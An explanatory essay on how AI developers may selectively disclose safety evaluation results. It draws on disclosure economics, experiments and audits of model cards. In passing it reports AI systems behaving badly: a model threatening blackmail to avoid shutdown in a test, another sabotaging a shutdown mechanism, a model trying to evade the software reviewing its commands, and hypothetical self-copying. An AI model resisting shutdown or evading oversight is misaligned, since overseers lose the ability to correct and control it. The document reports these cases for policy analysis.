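# Preventing selective disclosure of safety evidence by AI developers

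## What developers know about their models and how results are left out

AI developers test their models for dangerous behaviour and mostly decide for themselves which results others see. Selective disclosure means publishing favourable results while keeping adverse results on the same question confidential. An adverse result is an evaluation result or incident that makes a model or its developer look less safe. Customers, legislators and outside researchers get much of what they know about a new model from the developer's own documents. If a document contains five reassuring results, readers cannot tell from those results whether the developer ran five tests or eight.

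### Safety evaluations and who runs them

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to do so, or whether its safeguards hold. To find out what a model can do, testers might give it a computer network to break into and count the successes. To find out what it tends to do, they put it in a situation where misbehaving would give it an advantage and watch what happens. To test safeguards, they try to get forbidden answers out of the model or requests past its filters, which the industry calls red-teaming. The outcome is usually a rate, such as 37 successes in 200 attempts. That rate depends on the wording of the prompts, the number of tries, the tools the model has and the model version, so a developer can often get several different figures for what looks like the same question.

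Developers run many of these tests themselves, because they have the model first and can switch off its safeguards. They also bring in external evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims. One is METR, an American non-profit. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also reviews Anthropic's written arguments about risk.

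Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), also test models. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that some developers promised the British government early or priority access to their models for safety research. Outside testers, whether governmental or not, generally work with the access the developer grants them.

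### From the log to the launch announcement

The internal log is the fullest record of an evaluation. It contains every transcript and score, along with abandoned runs, software faults and results from early versions of the model. The developer may use this material to write a risk report, a periodic document in which it argues how large the risks from its models are. Developers often keep a full version of the report private and publish a redacted version, from which they have removed some passages.

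A new model comes with a system card, also called a model card, which reports the model's tests, known risks and safeguards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes such cards as an important mechanism for public accountability. The launch announcement comes last and may reduce all of this to a paragraph and a chart.

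People shorten the record at each step, mostly for the innocent reason that no reader wants a hundred thousand transcripts. System cards have still grown much longer. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts six pages of assessment in the June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview.

A long model card may still be incomplete, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with ongoing access like an employee's. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes one of his reasons: Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

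Ball also gives an example of how a result can be public and still not reach the people who use the product. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic published research on a model that it had deliberately trained in settings where cheating was possible. In Claude Code, the company's programming tool, this model tried to get around the software reviewing its commands in 38% of sessions under one prompt and 86% under a more aggressive one. Ball found that the security page for Claude Code's users covered only outside attackers. Ball concedes that the model was a broken research specimen, and that the ordinary model it started from tried the same thing in 0% and 2% of cases. Anthropic hid nothing, so this is at most loosely related to selective disclosure.

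### Nine ways to lose a result

Adverse evidence can drop out at any point between the decision to test and the day of the launch. The examples below are invented.

- The developer does not run the test. A team suspects that its model could help someone make a nerve agent, and skips the chemistry evaluation.
- The developer runs the test and does not report it. In one trial the model copies itself to an outside server, and the system card has no section on self-copying.
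- The developer reports the best of several runs. Three rounds of attacks get past the safeguards 9%, 14% and 3% of the time, and the card gives 3%.
- The developer reports only one state of the safeguards. One card gives the model's 99% refusal rate with filters on and omits the working malware it wrote with them off. Another gives the bare model's low score on a weapons test and omits that the filters failed under attack.
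- The developer redefines a threshold after the result. Company policy requires extra security at a score of 50%, the model scores 56%, and the next edition of the policy puts the line at 60%.
- A vague summary replaces a number. "Broadly in line with earlier models" stands where the log shows a rise from 12% to 31%.
- The developer redacts the passage. The public risk report blacks out a paragraph on a failed monitoring system and cites commercial sensitivity.
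- The developer chooses a friendly evaluator. Of three candidates, the contract goes to the one that has never criticised a client in print.
- The developer waits. The model goes on sale in March, and the card with the worrying result appears in May.

Reporting only the best of several runs can make a model look much safer than it is. Suppose a test gives an alarming result 70% of the time, because the model's answers vary from run to run. A developer that runs the test once has a 30% chance of a clean result. If it runs the test five times, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one clean result is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The developer can then publish an accurate figure from a clean run without mentioning the alarming ones.

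A test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user can get out of the product, while a test with them off measures what someone could do after defeating the filters or stealing the model. Neither result can substitute for the other. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, an article on AI safety documents, argues for keeping the state of the safeguards visible, along with the threshold rule, exactly what was tested, and the remaining uncertainty. Without the threshold rule, a reader cannot notice that the threshold has changed.

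Several of these gaps appear in real reports. *EvalCards* (2025) found in case studies of recent model releases that developers often gave a score without the metric behind it, or named a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) without explaining what it was meant to measure. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most existing evaluation reports left out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. These gaps do not prove a motive, since haste would explain many of them as well as deliberate omission would. But without these details about the auditors, a reader cannot tell a friendly evaluator from a demanding one.

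A test that was never run is the hardest omission to detect, because it leaves no result in the log for an auditor or a court to find. A disclosure rule could make such omissions more common. Kolt and colleagues warn that some developers may choose to test less rigorously if the law forces them to reveal what their safety tests find.

### Lying, secrecy and hazardous detail

A developer can disclose evidence selectively without publishing a false statement. Ball explains that a company's account of its own incidents is incomplete, even when nobody lies, because "somebody employed by the company decides where the account stops". Amodei made the graver charge of lying in September 2026, in an interview that CBS News ran under his words "For too long the industry lied" (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026)). A lie about a test result is comparatively simple to judge once the record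 comes out, because it conflicts with the record, while every statement in a selective disclosure may match it.

General secrecy differs from selective disclosure. A developer that never discusses how it built a model or what data it used is keeping a trade secret, and readers know that they have not been told. Selective disclosure involves a partial account that invites readers to draw a conclusion about safety that the missing results would undermine. Developers can usually protect trade secrets without hiding adverse results. Under the reporting scheme that Kolt and colleagues propose, for example, an incident report would describe the hazardous use of a model but leave out its architecture, training methods, computing power and data.

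Some withholding is justified. A developer should not publish a model's workable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen in the system card. Kolt and colleagues propose sending such results to government, and to other developers and independent experts who can keep them secure. They list the risk of malicious actors obtaining this information separately from the risk of developers reporting inaccurately or incompletely, and the two risks call for different remedies.

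One rough check is to ask whether the developer would have withheld the same kind of detail if the result had been good. If a company publishes its full method when tests show its model can't help with bioweapons, but withholds it on security grounds when they show the model can, that explanation is hard to believe. The check is imperfect because adverse results are more useful to an attacker than favourable ones, and an unfixed flaw in a safeguard may have to stay secret for a while. In most other cases, the developer can disclose that a problem exists and how large it is without explaining how to exploit it.

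### Incentives for silence and for candour

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, explain why a developer might hesitate to report. Bad news about a model can harm the company's reputation and business and expose it to more lawsuits. Reports may also give commercially sensitive information to competitors. A developer that reports alone takes on these risks while its rivals do not, so each has reason to wait for assurances that the others will report too.

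Fear of regulators also gives developers a reason to leave out results. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it warned investors of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on AI safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning applies to the whole industry, however, and probably does a company less harm than reporting that its current model failed a test.

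Reputation and staff are the main forces that push developers towards candour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media. Amodei is a chief executive describing his own firm's strategy, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers. It is weaker against selective disclosure, because recruits and customers can reward only what they can see, and they are much less likely to notice a missing result than a long system card.

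A developer's corporate form may make disclosure slightly easier. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. This gives directors some room to accept a commercial loss for the sake of openness, but does not oblige them to publish any particular result.

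The best-known example of how candour can hurt a developer dates from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes the test that drew attention. Anthropic's testers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to internal emails. The emails showed that a newer AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. When the testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, it frequently threatened to expose the affair if the engineer shut it down. The testers had built the scenario to force a choice between accepting shutdown and manipulating someone.

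News outlets reported in headlines that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". People on social media attacked Anthropic over another test in the card, in which the model had reported its users' wrongdoing to the authorities, and some said the results made them distrust the model and the company. Goldman called the disclosure "transparent" but thought the reaction would probably make other developers less forthcoming.

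The timing complicates that prediction. Google had already released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring, weeks before publishing its model card, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying it was not a "frontier" model. Fear of these headlines cannot explain either decision, though a general fear of bad press might. Keeping quiet also does not guarantee good coverage. Within days of the Opus 4 launch, an outside group, Palisade Research, announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Goldman's account does not suggest that OpenAI had seen this behaviour and concealed it.

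Goldman reports that Anthropic's disclosure drew hostile coverage and angry posts but lost it no customers. The company went on to publish much longer cards. But Anthropic recruits and sells partly on its reputation for caution, and a developer without that reputation could expect the same hostile coverage and less credit for disclosing.

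## Theory and experiments on what silence reveals

When a system card omits a result, readers can try to infer why. Economists have studied this kind of inference since the early 1980s, mostly in markets where sellers know more about a product than buyers do. They found that under certain conditions, a seller gains nothing by hiding bad news, because buyers assume the worst about any seller who stays silent. AI developers meet only some of those conditions.

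### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box that may hold from zero to 100 apples. The buyer knows the seller has counted them. The seller is allowed to be vague but not to lie. If the seller promises "at least six", the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and got a better price. If the seller says nothing, the buyer can conclude that the box is empty.

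The same reasoning works for a safety score. Suppose every developer has a score between 0 and 100, where higher is safer and all scores are equally likely, and readers know the score exists. Readers might first assume that a silent developer has an average score of 50. Every developer above 50 then gains by publishing, which leaves only those below 50 silent, so readers lower their estimate to 25. Developers between 25 and 50 now gain by publishing too, and the estimate falls to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every developer has published except one with a score of zero, which gains nothing either way.

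Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman trying to persuade a buyer. The buyer suspects that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. If AI developers were in this position, a law against lying would make a duty to disclose unnecessary.

The argument depends on the reader knowing that the developer has a result. Milgrom concedes that his buyer must be able to verify both the facts about the product and the statement "I have reported everything I know". Few readers of a system card could verify such a statement from a developer.

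The developer must also be able to prove its result. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". A failure rate on a fixed set of attacks is easier to verify than a statement that a model's safeguards are robust, at least if outsiders can rerun the test.

Disclosure must also cost nothing. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, show that a firm with a cost of disclosure publishes only if its result beats the market's assumption about silent firms by more than that cost. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the cost is worth ten points, the cut-off is 20. Silent developers then average 10, and a developer with a score of 20 would also be left with 10 after subtracting the cost of disclosure. For an AI developer, disclosure might show competitors how it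 tests or bring a week of bad headlines.

Finally, the reader's opinion has to matter to the developer. In these models it does, because buyers pay less for a product they believe is worse. But a company that buys a coding assistant loses little if the same model helps a stranger make a pathogen, so it has little reason to punish the developer for silence about that risk. Pressure over such risks has to come from regulators, staff or the public, whose behavior the market models do not describe well.

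### When readers cannot tell whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. In one of his explanations, investors are unsure whether the manager has any information to release. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea. Because a manager who has no information cannot prove it, a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has none.

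We can work this out exactly for the safety score. A developer holds a result with probability p. Otherwise it has none, perhaps because it never ran the test. Readers cannot tell whether a silent developer has no result or is withholding one. A developer with a result publishes it if the score is above some threshold t and otherwise says nothing. A developer whose score is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so t equals the score that readers assume when a developer publishes nothing.

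Silent developers fall into two groups. Those without a result make up a share 1 − p of all developers, and their true scores average 50. Those hiding a result make up a share p × t/100, and their scores average t/2. The reader's estimate is the weighted average of the two groups:

t = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × (t/100)]

Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

p × t²/200 + (1 − p) × t − 50 × (1 − p) = 0

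Its positive solution is:

t = 100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

For p = 0.5, the square root of 1 − p is 0.707 and t is 70.7/1.707, or 41.4. For p = 0.9, the square root is 0.316 and t is 31.6/1.316, or 24.0. As p approaches 1, the square root and t both approach zero, which brings back full unravelling.

| Probability that a developer holds a result | Threshold below which it stays silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result | Average hidden score |
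|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.4 | 29% | 20.7 |
| 0.9 | 24.0 | 68% | 12.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.1 | 90% | 4.5 |
| 0.999 | 3.1 | 97% | 1.5 |

Readers in this model know exactly how developers decide what to disclose, and their estimate is right on average across all silent developers. But they cannot tell developers hiding bad results from those without a result, so they overrate the first group and underrate the second. At p = 0.5, they credit every silent developer with 41.4, while the hidden scores average 20.7 and the developers without a result average 50.

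The threshold below which developers can withhold scores also falls slowly as readers become more certain that a result exists. Even when readers are 99% sure, developers can withhold the worst 9% of scores, which are the ones a safety regulator would most want to see.

Smith suggests that Dye's model suits cases like clinical trials, whose results arrive at times outsiders cannot predict, but that the cost of disclosure better explains silence when managers clearly have the information. AI developers probably fit both cases. An informed reader can assume that a leading developer has run some test for help with biological weapons, so silence on that subject is suspicious. But the reader does not know whether the developer ever tried a particular experiment on self-copying or had an incident with an internal system.

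Jung and Kwon also describe how bad news from another source can expose withholding. Managers may respond by releasing information that shows things are less bad than investors feared, which reveals that they had been withholding it. Suppose an outside group reports that a model's safeguards failed in 40% of attacks, and the next day the developer publishes an internal figure of 25%. Publishing that figure before the outside report would have made the developer look worse than staying silent, but now it makes the developer look better. Unless the developer could have run the test overnight, it probably had the figure already.

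Smith points out that company managers volunteer bad news about earnings more often than voluntary disclosure models can explain. In these models, managers care only about today's share price, but real managers may want a reputation for frankness or fear a lawsuit over late disclosure. Anthropic's publication of the blackmail test in 2025 is hard to explain without some motive of this kind.

### Proof that a test took place

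In the worked example, raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 cuts the share of results that developers withhold from 41% to 9%, without any duty to publish a score. A public, dated record that a developer ran a particular test could therefore achieve much of what a disclosure rule would. Registers of clinical trials apply this idea to medicines. The record has to be specific, because the common knowledge that AI developers test their models does not help a reader work out whether a particular missing result exists.

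A developer that never ran the test would also benefit from proof that it hadn't, since this would show that its silence was innocent. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes that a firm cannot buy such proof from a private auditor, because the auditor cannot discover everything the firm knows. A state can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas backed by criminal penalties. This is a reason to give a public body the power to check the list of tests, even if private evaluators do most of the examination.

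Penalties for withholding information are an alternative, but raising them can reduce disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who has a duty to disclose and must pay damages to buyers if an investigator later finds that it withheld information. The damages are a multiple of the amount that buyers overpaid. Over a wide range of conditions, the seller disclosed less often when the multiple was higher.

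This result has two causes. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing, which makes silence more attractive. And damages do not change the seller's choice as long as the expected payment is smaller than the gain. With a one-in-five chance of detection and damages of three times the overpayment, a seller who gains $10 million from silence expects to pay $6 million, leaving an expected net gain of $4 million.

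Fining AI developers would avoid the problem with compensation, because the money would go to the state and not to readers of their reports. But if investigators find one withheld result in five, the fine would still have to exceed five times the developer's gain from withholding a result to deter anyone.

### The best of ten runs

A developer can publish its best score on a test and withhold the others. Suppose it runs the same test ten times, and the scores follow a bell curve around the true score. The best of the ten will average about 1.54 standard deviations above the true score (a standard deviation measures how much the runs vary). If the true score is 60 and the standard deviation is 4, the developer can expect a best run of about 66. The average gain is 0.56 standard deviations with two runs, 1.16 with five and 2.51 with a hundred.

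Milgrom analysed a situation much like this one. In his model, a salesman has several independent observations about a product, and the buyer has time to take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer expects this and assumes that the omitted observations are no better than the worst of those reported, so the salesman does not fool the buyer.

But Milgrom's buyer knows how many observations there are. If a developer publishes the best of ten runs, a reader who knows there were ten can correct the score by subtracting 1.54 standard deviations. If the reader knows only that there were between one and a hundred runs, the right correction could be anything from zero to 2.51 standard deviations. Researchers have found this kind of selection on AI leaderboards, where outsiders usually saw only the winning entry.

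Publishing the number of runs lets readers correct for the bias in a best score, but it doesn't recover all the information. The best of ten runs, after correction, still misses the true score by about 0.59 standard deviations, while the average of ten runs misses by about 0.32. The maximum of ten runs is therefore about as informative as the average of three. A rule on repeated tests would be more useful if it required developers to report the average and the spread as well as the number of runs.

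These figures apply if the runs differ only by chance. A developer that also changes the prompts or tools between runs can find larger differences, and no standard correction exists for them.

### Whether a duty to disclose deters testing

Compulsory disclosure may lead a developer to learn less about its own model. Kolt and colleagues raised this worry about AI, and economists had analyzed it earlier for product safety. Polinsky and Shavell credit Joseph Farrell (1986) and Shavell (1994) with observing that firms have more reason to acquire information when they don't have to disclose it.

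In Polinsky and Shavell's own model, a firm can pay for research into how much harm its product will cause. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good news and withholds bad news. If disclosure is compulsory, it must publish both. Research is worth more to the firm under the voluntary rule because the firm can hide bad news, and because consumers suspect a firm that does no research of hiding something. Under the compulsory rule, consumers have no such suspicion, so the firm is not penalized for doing no research.

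In the safety score example, a developer has more to gain from testing under voluntary disclosure than under compulsory disclosure. Suppose its reward rises point for point with readers' estimate of its safety. Under compulsory disclosure, an untested developer gets 50. A tested one also gets 50 on average, because good and bad scores cancel out, so testing gains it nothing. Under voluntary disclosure with p = 0.5, an untested developer gets 41.4. A tested one gets its actual score if that is higher than 41.4, and 41.4 otherwise. That averages 58.6, so testing gains it about 17 points.

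In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the firm can also adjust its price once it knows the risk, so research is still worth something to the firm even if it must disclose what it finds. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the research is worth half as much to the firm as it is to society.

*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) finds that, in the special case where tests cost nothing, firms disclose more when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. A firm under a mandatory rule may decline even a free test, because it would have to publish a bad result. If disclosure is voluntary, consumers do not believe a firm that claims never to have run a free test. They treat its silence as bad news, and unravelling pushes firms to test and publish.

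Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Their case for voluntary disclosure is that more firms discover that their products are safe and say so, and consumers buy things they would otherwise have avoided. This case is weaker for dangerous AI capabilities, where the main worry is that a company will find evidence of danger and not tell anyone outside.

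However, their model doesn't let a firm fix its product after a bad result. A developer that tests in private and repairs what it finds does some good even if it publishes nothing, and a rule that discouraged the test would lose that benefit. The chance to fix problems also gives developers a reason to keep testing whatever the disclosure rule, as does liability. Polinsky and Shavell show that a firm that must pay for all the harm it causes, whether or not it was careless, gains nothing by hiding risks from consumers. If users can reduce the harm by taking care, such a firm will even want to tell them bad news so that they take the right amount of care. It pays for the harm and also bears the cost of their precautions indirectly, because people buy less of a product that takes more care to use.

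The usual reply to the deterrence argument is that governments should require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would not harm research if a government could perfectly control how much research firms do, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. For example, American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one or for how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test for resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not for whether the smoke is toxic.

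A list of required AI tests would have the same gaps, and they would probably appear faster, because new models acquire abilities that nobody thought to put on the list. A duty to test removes developers' incentive to stay ignorant of the hazards it covers, but they still have a reason not to look for others.

Compulsory testing could make society better or worse off, according to *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information* (Golding, 1982), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. Who designs the test also matters. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) shows that when sellers choose both the test and what to disclose, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and that a regulator could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. An AI developer that is required to test but free to choose the test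 can comply by choosing an easy one.

### How people read silence

Unravelling also requires readers to be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could report it or leave the message blank, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and senders earned more when the guesses were high. Receivers knew that every sender had a number, and reporting was free, so in theory only senders with a 1 had no reason to report.

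Senders in fact reported high numbers and withheld low ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about blank messages and guessed too high. If senders hide every 1 and 2, the number behind a blank message averages 1.5, and a receiver who guesses 2.5 rewards the sender for withholding it. Jin and colleagues also asked players what they expected of each other. Senders' beliefs about receivers' guesses were accurate on average, and senders who expected higher guesses withheld more, so many of them withheld numbers because they gained from it.

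Players lacked scepticism when they did not get repeated feedback about the true numbers. Readers of AI safety reports are mostly in that position, since they seldom learn what a developer left out.

If some readers are credulous, developers gain from hiding low safety scores even when everyone knows a result exists (p = 1). In the earlier example, let a fraction n of readers treat silence as average and assume a score of 50, while the others correctly infer the average of the hidden scores, t/2. A developer that cares about the average opinion then hides every score below t = 100n/(1 + n). This threshold is 16.7 if one reader in five is credulous and 33.3 if one in two is. Proof that a test took place therefore prompts less disclosure to a general audience than to a specialised one, which has fewer credulous readers.

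The experiment isolates the readers' mistake better than any market could, because its design rules out other explanations for silence. But its players guessed numbers for small sums, while some readers of system cards are professionals who compare many of them and know which tests to expect. However, a missing section in a 200-page card is much harder to notice than a blank message, which probably makes the problem worse for AI reports, at least among non-specialist readers.

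Film studios provide a test with more money at stake. They sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens, usually because they expect bad reviews. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied about 1,300 films widely released in the United States between 2000 and 2009. Films that opened without reviews earned roughly 10 to 30% more at the domestic box office than similar films that critics had seen, and their audiences tended to be disappointed. An earlier version of the study found no such gain in sales abroad or on DVD, which came after reviews had appeared.

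Some filmgoers evidently failed to treat the missing reviews as a warning. But studios choose which films to withhold, and those films may have had an appeal the researchers could not measure. Buying a cinema ticket is also a small, quick decision. A company choosing an AI supplier has more reason to ask what is missing, and can require the supplier to disclose it in a contract.

Alan Mathios studied salad dressing, whose makers could almost certainly tell buyers how much fat it contained, because they could find out cheaply. Before 1994, American food companies could choose whether to print nutrition labels on most products. Using supermarket sales data from New York State, Mathios found that the low-fat dressings carried labels and most of the fattier ones did not. The unlabelled dressings still varied a good deal in fat, and the fattiest of them lost sales after labels became compulsory.

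So unravelling had stopped partway, and shoppers had not inferred everything they could from a missing label. The study is good evidence that a duty to disclose can add information even when everyone knows that the seller has it. It is weaker evidence about how people would use an AI safety report, because fat content is a single number on the bottle and the shopper who reads it is the one who eats the dressing.

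A column on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes from this kind of research that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". AI reports could do this with a standard list of tests that shows a blank wherever a developer gave no result. Readers would then at least notice the omissions, though the experiment suggests that some would still draw overly favorable conclusions from them.

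Restaurant hygiene grades go further by showing customers a simple result. Los Angeles County began issuing grade cards in 1998, based on inspections by its own officials, and many of its cities required restaurants to post them. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose and that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene. Scores also rose where posting was optional. This fits the unravelling argument, because customers there could know that every restaurant had a grade, even if it wasn't posted.

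Jin and Leslie also reported a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning, but this finding has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found in 2019 that California's largest salmonella outbreak had struck the south of the state just before grading began. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same fall. The remaining results suggest that a public grade can change what businesses do. But the county's inspectors decided what to measure and gave the grade, and restaurants could not run several inspections themselves and post only the best result.

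## Audits of what AI developers publish

Unlike Los Angeles County, which sent its own inspectors into restaurants, people who want to check AI developers usually have only the published documents. They can compare these with a checklist or with someone else's measurements. Such audits find large gaps in what developers report, but they reveal much less about why the gaps exist.

### Releases without a safety result

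SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm found a published safety result that it could match to a specific model for 31 releases. Only nine of those results were available at or before launch, so first-day adopters of the other 22 models had no such result to consult. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information, but no result for that particular model.

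The count weights every release equally, so a minor update matters as much as a flagship. It also starts in 2021, before developers anywhere routinely published safety tests. It covers only Chinese companies, so it cannot be used to compare them with American ones.

SemiAnalysis notes that the companies could have run tests privately, a caveat that applies to every audit of public documents. When a result is missing, the developer may have run no test, withheld a good result or withheld a bad one, and the published document looks the same in all three cases. A developer may withhold a good result to keep its test questions out of other companies' training data, or because it did not bother to write up a minor model.

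In the worked example on silence, between 29% and 97% of silent developers were hiding a result, depending on how likely a developer was to have one. Those shares would mean between about 240 and 790 hidden results among the 813 silent releases. Counting more documents would not narrow that range, because the documents don't show how often developers test.

The figure also depends on what the auditor counts as disclosure. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share downloadable models. They searched each model's card for safety-related keywords from a US government list. Of the 500 models, 498 had a card, 376 (75%) had safety-specific content, and 256 had a card containing a keyword about chemical, biological,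 radiological or nuclear risks.

Most of the gap between 75% and SemiAnalysis's 3.6% probably comes from the difference in method. A keyword search counts a warning that a model "may generate harmful content", while SemiAnalysis required a test result. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections contained only such warnings, with no test method or observed failures. They also found almost no relationship between a model's popularity and how much its card discussed safety, so developers do not seem to gain downloads by publishing fuller cards. The amount of safety discussion depended far more on the developer, with Meta and Google using many more of the keywords than Alibaba's Qwen team.

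### Tests with safeguards on and off

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the American research non-profit FAR.AI, reviews leading developers' safety reports to see whether each developer tested its model without safeguards, with them, or both. A version without safeguards should refuse no requests. The team's shorter account, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), covers seven systems.

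| System | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Promised for later | Promised for later |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 | Yes, on a "low-refusal" version | No |
| Google Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, with little detail |
| Meta Llama 3.1 | One sentence, version unclear | One sentence, version unclear |
| Alibaba Qwen-2.5 | No | Basic |
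| DeepSeek R1 | No | No |

Only o1 had both. Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities", but did not give a score or say which version it had tested. Anthropic did not define "low-refusal", so readers could not tell how often the model had still declined to answer. In separate cybersecurity tests, Meta described some models as running "without guardrails", but those models still refused requests.

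The lack of results for models without safeguards mattered most for Gemini 1.5. Google published results only for the version with safeguards, but it let customers fine-tune the model, or train it further, on any data they chose. According to Bowen and colleagues, this made the safeguards trivial to remove.

FAR.AI then ran its own tests on four models. Because it had no access to versions without safeguards, it measured hazardous knowledge with chemistry questions too innocuous to trigger a refusal. It also rewrote those questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The two would look equally risky in a report that gave only the knowledge scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous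 requests but answered only 45% of the chemistry questions correctly, so a report that gave only compliance rates would not show that it knew less than o1.

Bowen and colleagues present these tests as a demonstration, not a formal safety evaluation. Their review is a close reading of a few reports from 2024 and early 2025, without numerical scores, and another reader might classify Meta's sentence differently. It shows that developers with similar products were publishing different halves of the evidence, but it cannot show whether any of them had run the tests for the other half.

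### Scores against a checklist

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, covers a much wider range of subjects. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their models after release. The 13 companies in the December 2025 edition scored an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average fell partly because the researchers had changed some of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

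A high score on this index is weak evidence that a company discloses adverse results. Most of the indicators measure other things, and a company can earn a point for describing one evaluation even if it omits another with worse results. IBM's lead shows that a large company can answer nearly all the questions, but IBM does not build the most capable models and probably has fewer alarming results to withhold.

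In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a narrower standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A developer that follows it explains which threat a test relates to, how it built and graded the test, how it drew out the model's best performance, how human experts compare, and how the result affected its conclusion about risk. This would expose a vague summary or an easy test much better than a general transparency score does. However, the standard mainly improves the description of tests that are already in a report, so a developer could describe those tests perfectly and still omit others.

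STREAM also has no tool to monitor who follows it, according to a comparison of reporting standards in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). The Evaluation Cards project, which is separate from the similarly named *EvalCards*, automatically collects results from leaderboards, testing software and contributors. By June 2026 it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues derived their checklist from a review of 52 papers and interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations.

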